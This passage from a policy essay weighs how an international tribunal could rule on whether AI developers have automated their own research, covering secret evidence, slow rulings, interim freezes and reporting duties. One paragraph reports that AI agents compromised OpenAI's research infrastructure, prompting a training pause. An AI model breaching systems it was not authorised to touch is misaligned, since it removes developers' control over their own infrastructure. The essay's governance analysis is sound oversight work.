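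Readers of the public documents can miss important details. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's range is so wide that the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless as a measurement, yet it would determine whether a fixed threshold of 2 had been met.

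Mowshowitz observes that public models' scores could support the view that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. But including recent unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Outside reviewers can also catch mistakes. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing survey response as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and the survey itself. A tribunal with only the public report could not have found errors in that material.

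Secrecy would make it hard for a tribunal under Draft B to get evidence. Courts normally show each side the evidence the other relies on, so in a case between the United States and China, the United States could have to give China the information most useful to Chinese developers. It would refuse, as Russia refused to describe its emergency to the WTO panel. That panel could turn to UN resolutions because the war was public knowledge, but the public does not know how much of its research a company has automated.

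The tribunal could appoint independent inspectors who read the records in confidence and report only their findings, though this would adopt much of Draft C. Or the treaty could let the tribunal presume that withheld records would have supported the complaint. The host state would then have to choose between disclosing secrets and accepting a halt, which would be harsh on a state that had real secrets but was doing no automated research.

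Draft A gives the decision to the party best able to obtain the evidence. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and no foreign tribunal has that power over an American company. But Draft A does not oblige the government to look for evidence, and a government that wants to avoid the duty is better off not knowing. Congress could also obtain the records and not share them with any other party.

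### Thirty-one months and seven months

The panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* reported about 31 months after Ukraine asked for consultations. OpenAI's completion rate for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. If another government had complained on 18 November 2026, the day OpenAI published its figures, a tribunal at the panel's pace would rule in June 2029. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, more than a year earlier. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

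The odds of success can keep growing even though the completion rate cannot exceed 100 percent. They rose from 23:77 to 46:54 between March and October 2026, a factor of about 2.9. If they continued to grow at that pace, agents would complete 97 percent of these tasks by October 2028. This extrapolates from only two points, but it shows how out of date the evidence could be by the time of a ruling.

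| Process or trend | Time |
|---|---|
| *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, from request for consultations to report | About 31 months |
| METR's published view of Anthropic's July models | About 16 weeks after the date of the models |
| METR's assessment, from starting work to publication | About 12 weeks |
| American court ruling on the 2026 import surcharge | Under 3 months |
| Restoring UN sanctions on Iran | 30 days |
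| Doubling of OpenAI's completion rate | 7 months |
| Doubling of agent use by OpenAI's researchers | About 1 month |

The last row comes from Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, which values the agents' work at the prices OpenAI charges customers. If agent use doubled every month, it would grow about sevenfold in the 12 weeks METR needed. Usage is a poor measure of progress, but a judge who relied on hours worked would find that the answer had changed during the case.

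The comparison is somewhat unfair to courts, because about six of the 31 months passed before the WTO set up the panel, and a permanent tribunal could start sooner. The METR assessment used the equivalent of only two and a half full-time staff, so a larger team could probably finish faster. But the company cooperated with METR. A government that contested every request for documents could make an expert panel almost as slow as a court.

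### Interim effect, deadlines and reporting

A treaty could impose some duties while the judge was still deciding on a complaint. Any party could file one, and a small committee would check within days whether it had a serious basis. If it did, the host state would have to preserve records, admit inspectors and freeze its largest training runs until the ruling. The lighter these duties were, the less a rival would gain from a baseless complaint.

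OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 suggests that a short freeze is feasible but easy to design badly. After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it restricted work on its Astra model because of possible hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power it devoted to Astra-class models for this work fell by 59 percent, but increased work on other models offset about 85 percent of the decline. An interim freeze on one named model would probably shift research to others, so a freeze would need to cover the developer's total computing power for training.

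Deadlines help only if missing them has consequences. Delay benefits the host state because its developers can keep working, so the treaty could count the milestone as reached if the tribunal or panel has not ruled within, say, 90 days. A state with good evidence that its developers were below the milestone would then want to share that evidence quickly. The rule would need an exception for delays that the complaining state caused, or a rival could file a vague complaint and wait for the deadline to pass.

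A duty to report would do most to help Draft A, since a government could no longer stay silent without explaining the published figures. Each developer could report monthly on task completion, hours worked and speed of progress, including results for unreleased models. The treaty would have to specify the methods in advance. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded and left out those with uncertain outcomes. It also counted some people who manage projects or build infrastructure as "researchers". Another company could make different choices and produce figures that are not comparable with OpenAI's.

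Some developers might accept such a duty. OpenAI wrote in September that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards AI that improves itself. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist also called for mandatory safety rules. Inspectors could see the full reports, and the public version could show what the company had withheld and how far the conclusions depended on it, as METR's does. Reporting would have to start well below the milestone. A duty that began when agents could complete a quarter of tasks that take two to four hours would have taken effect at OpenAI soon after March 2026, giving a judge several months of comparable figures before the rate approached half.
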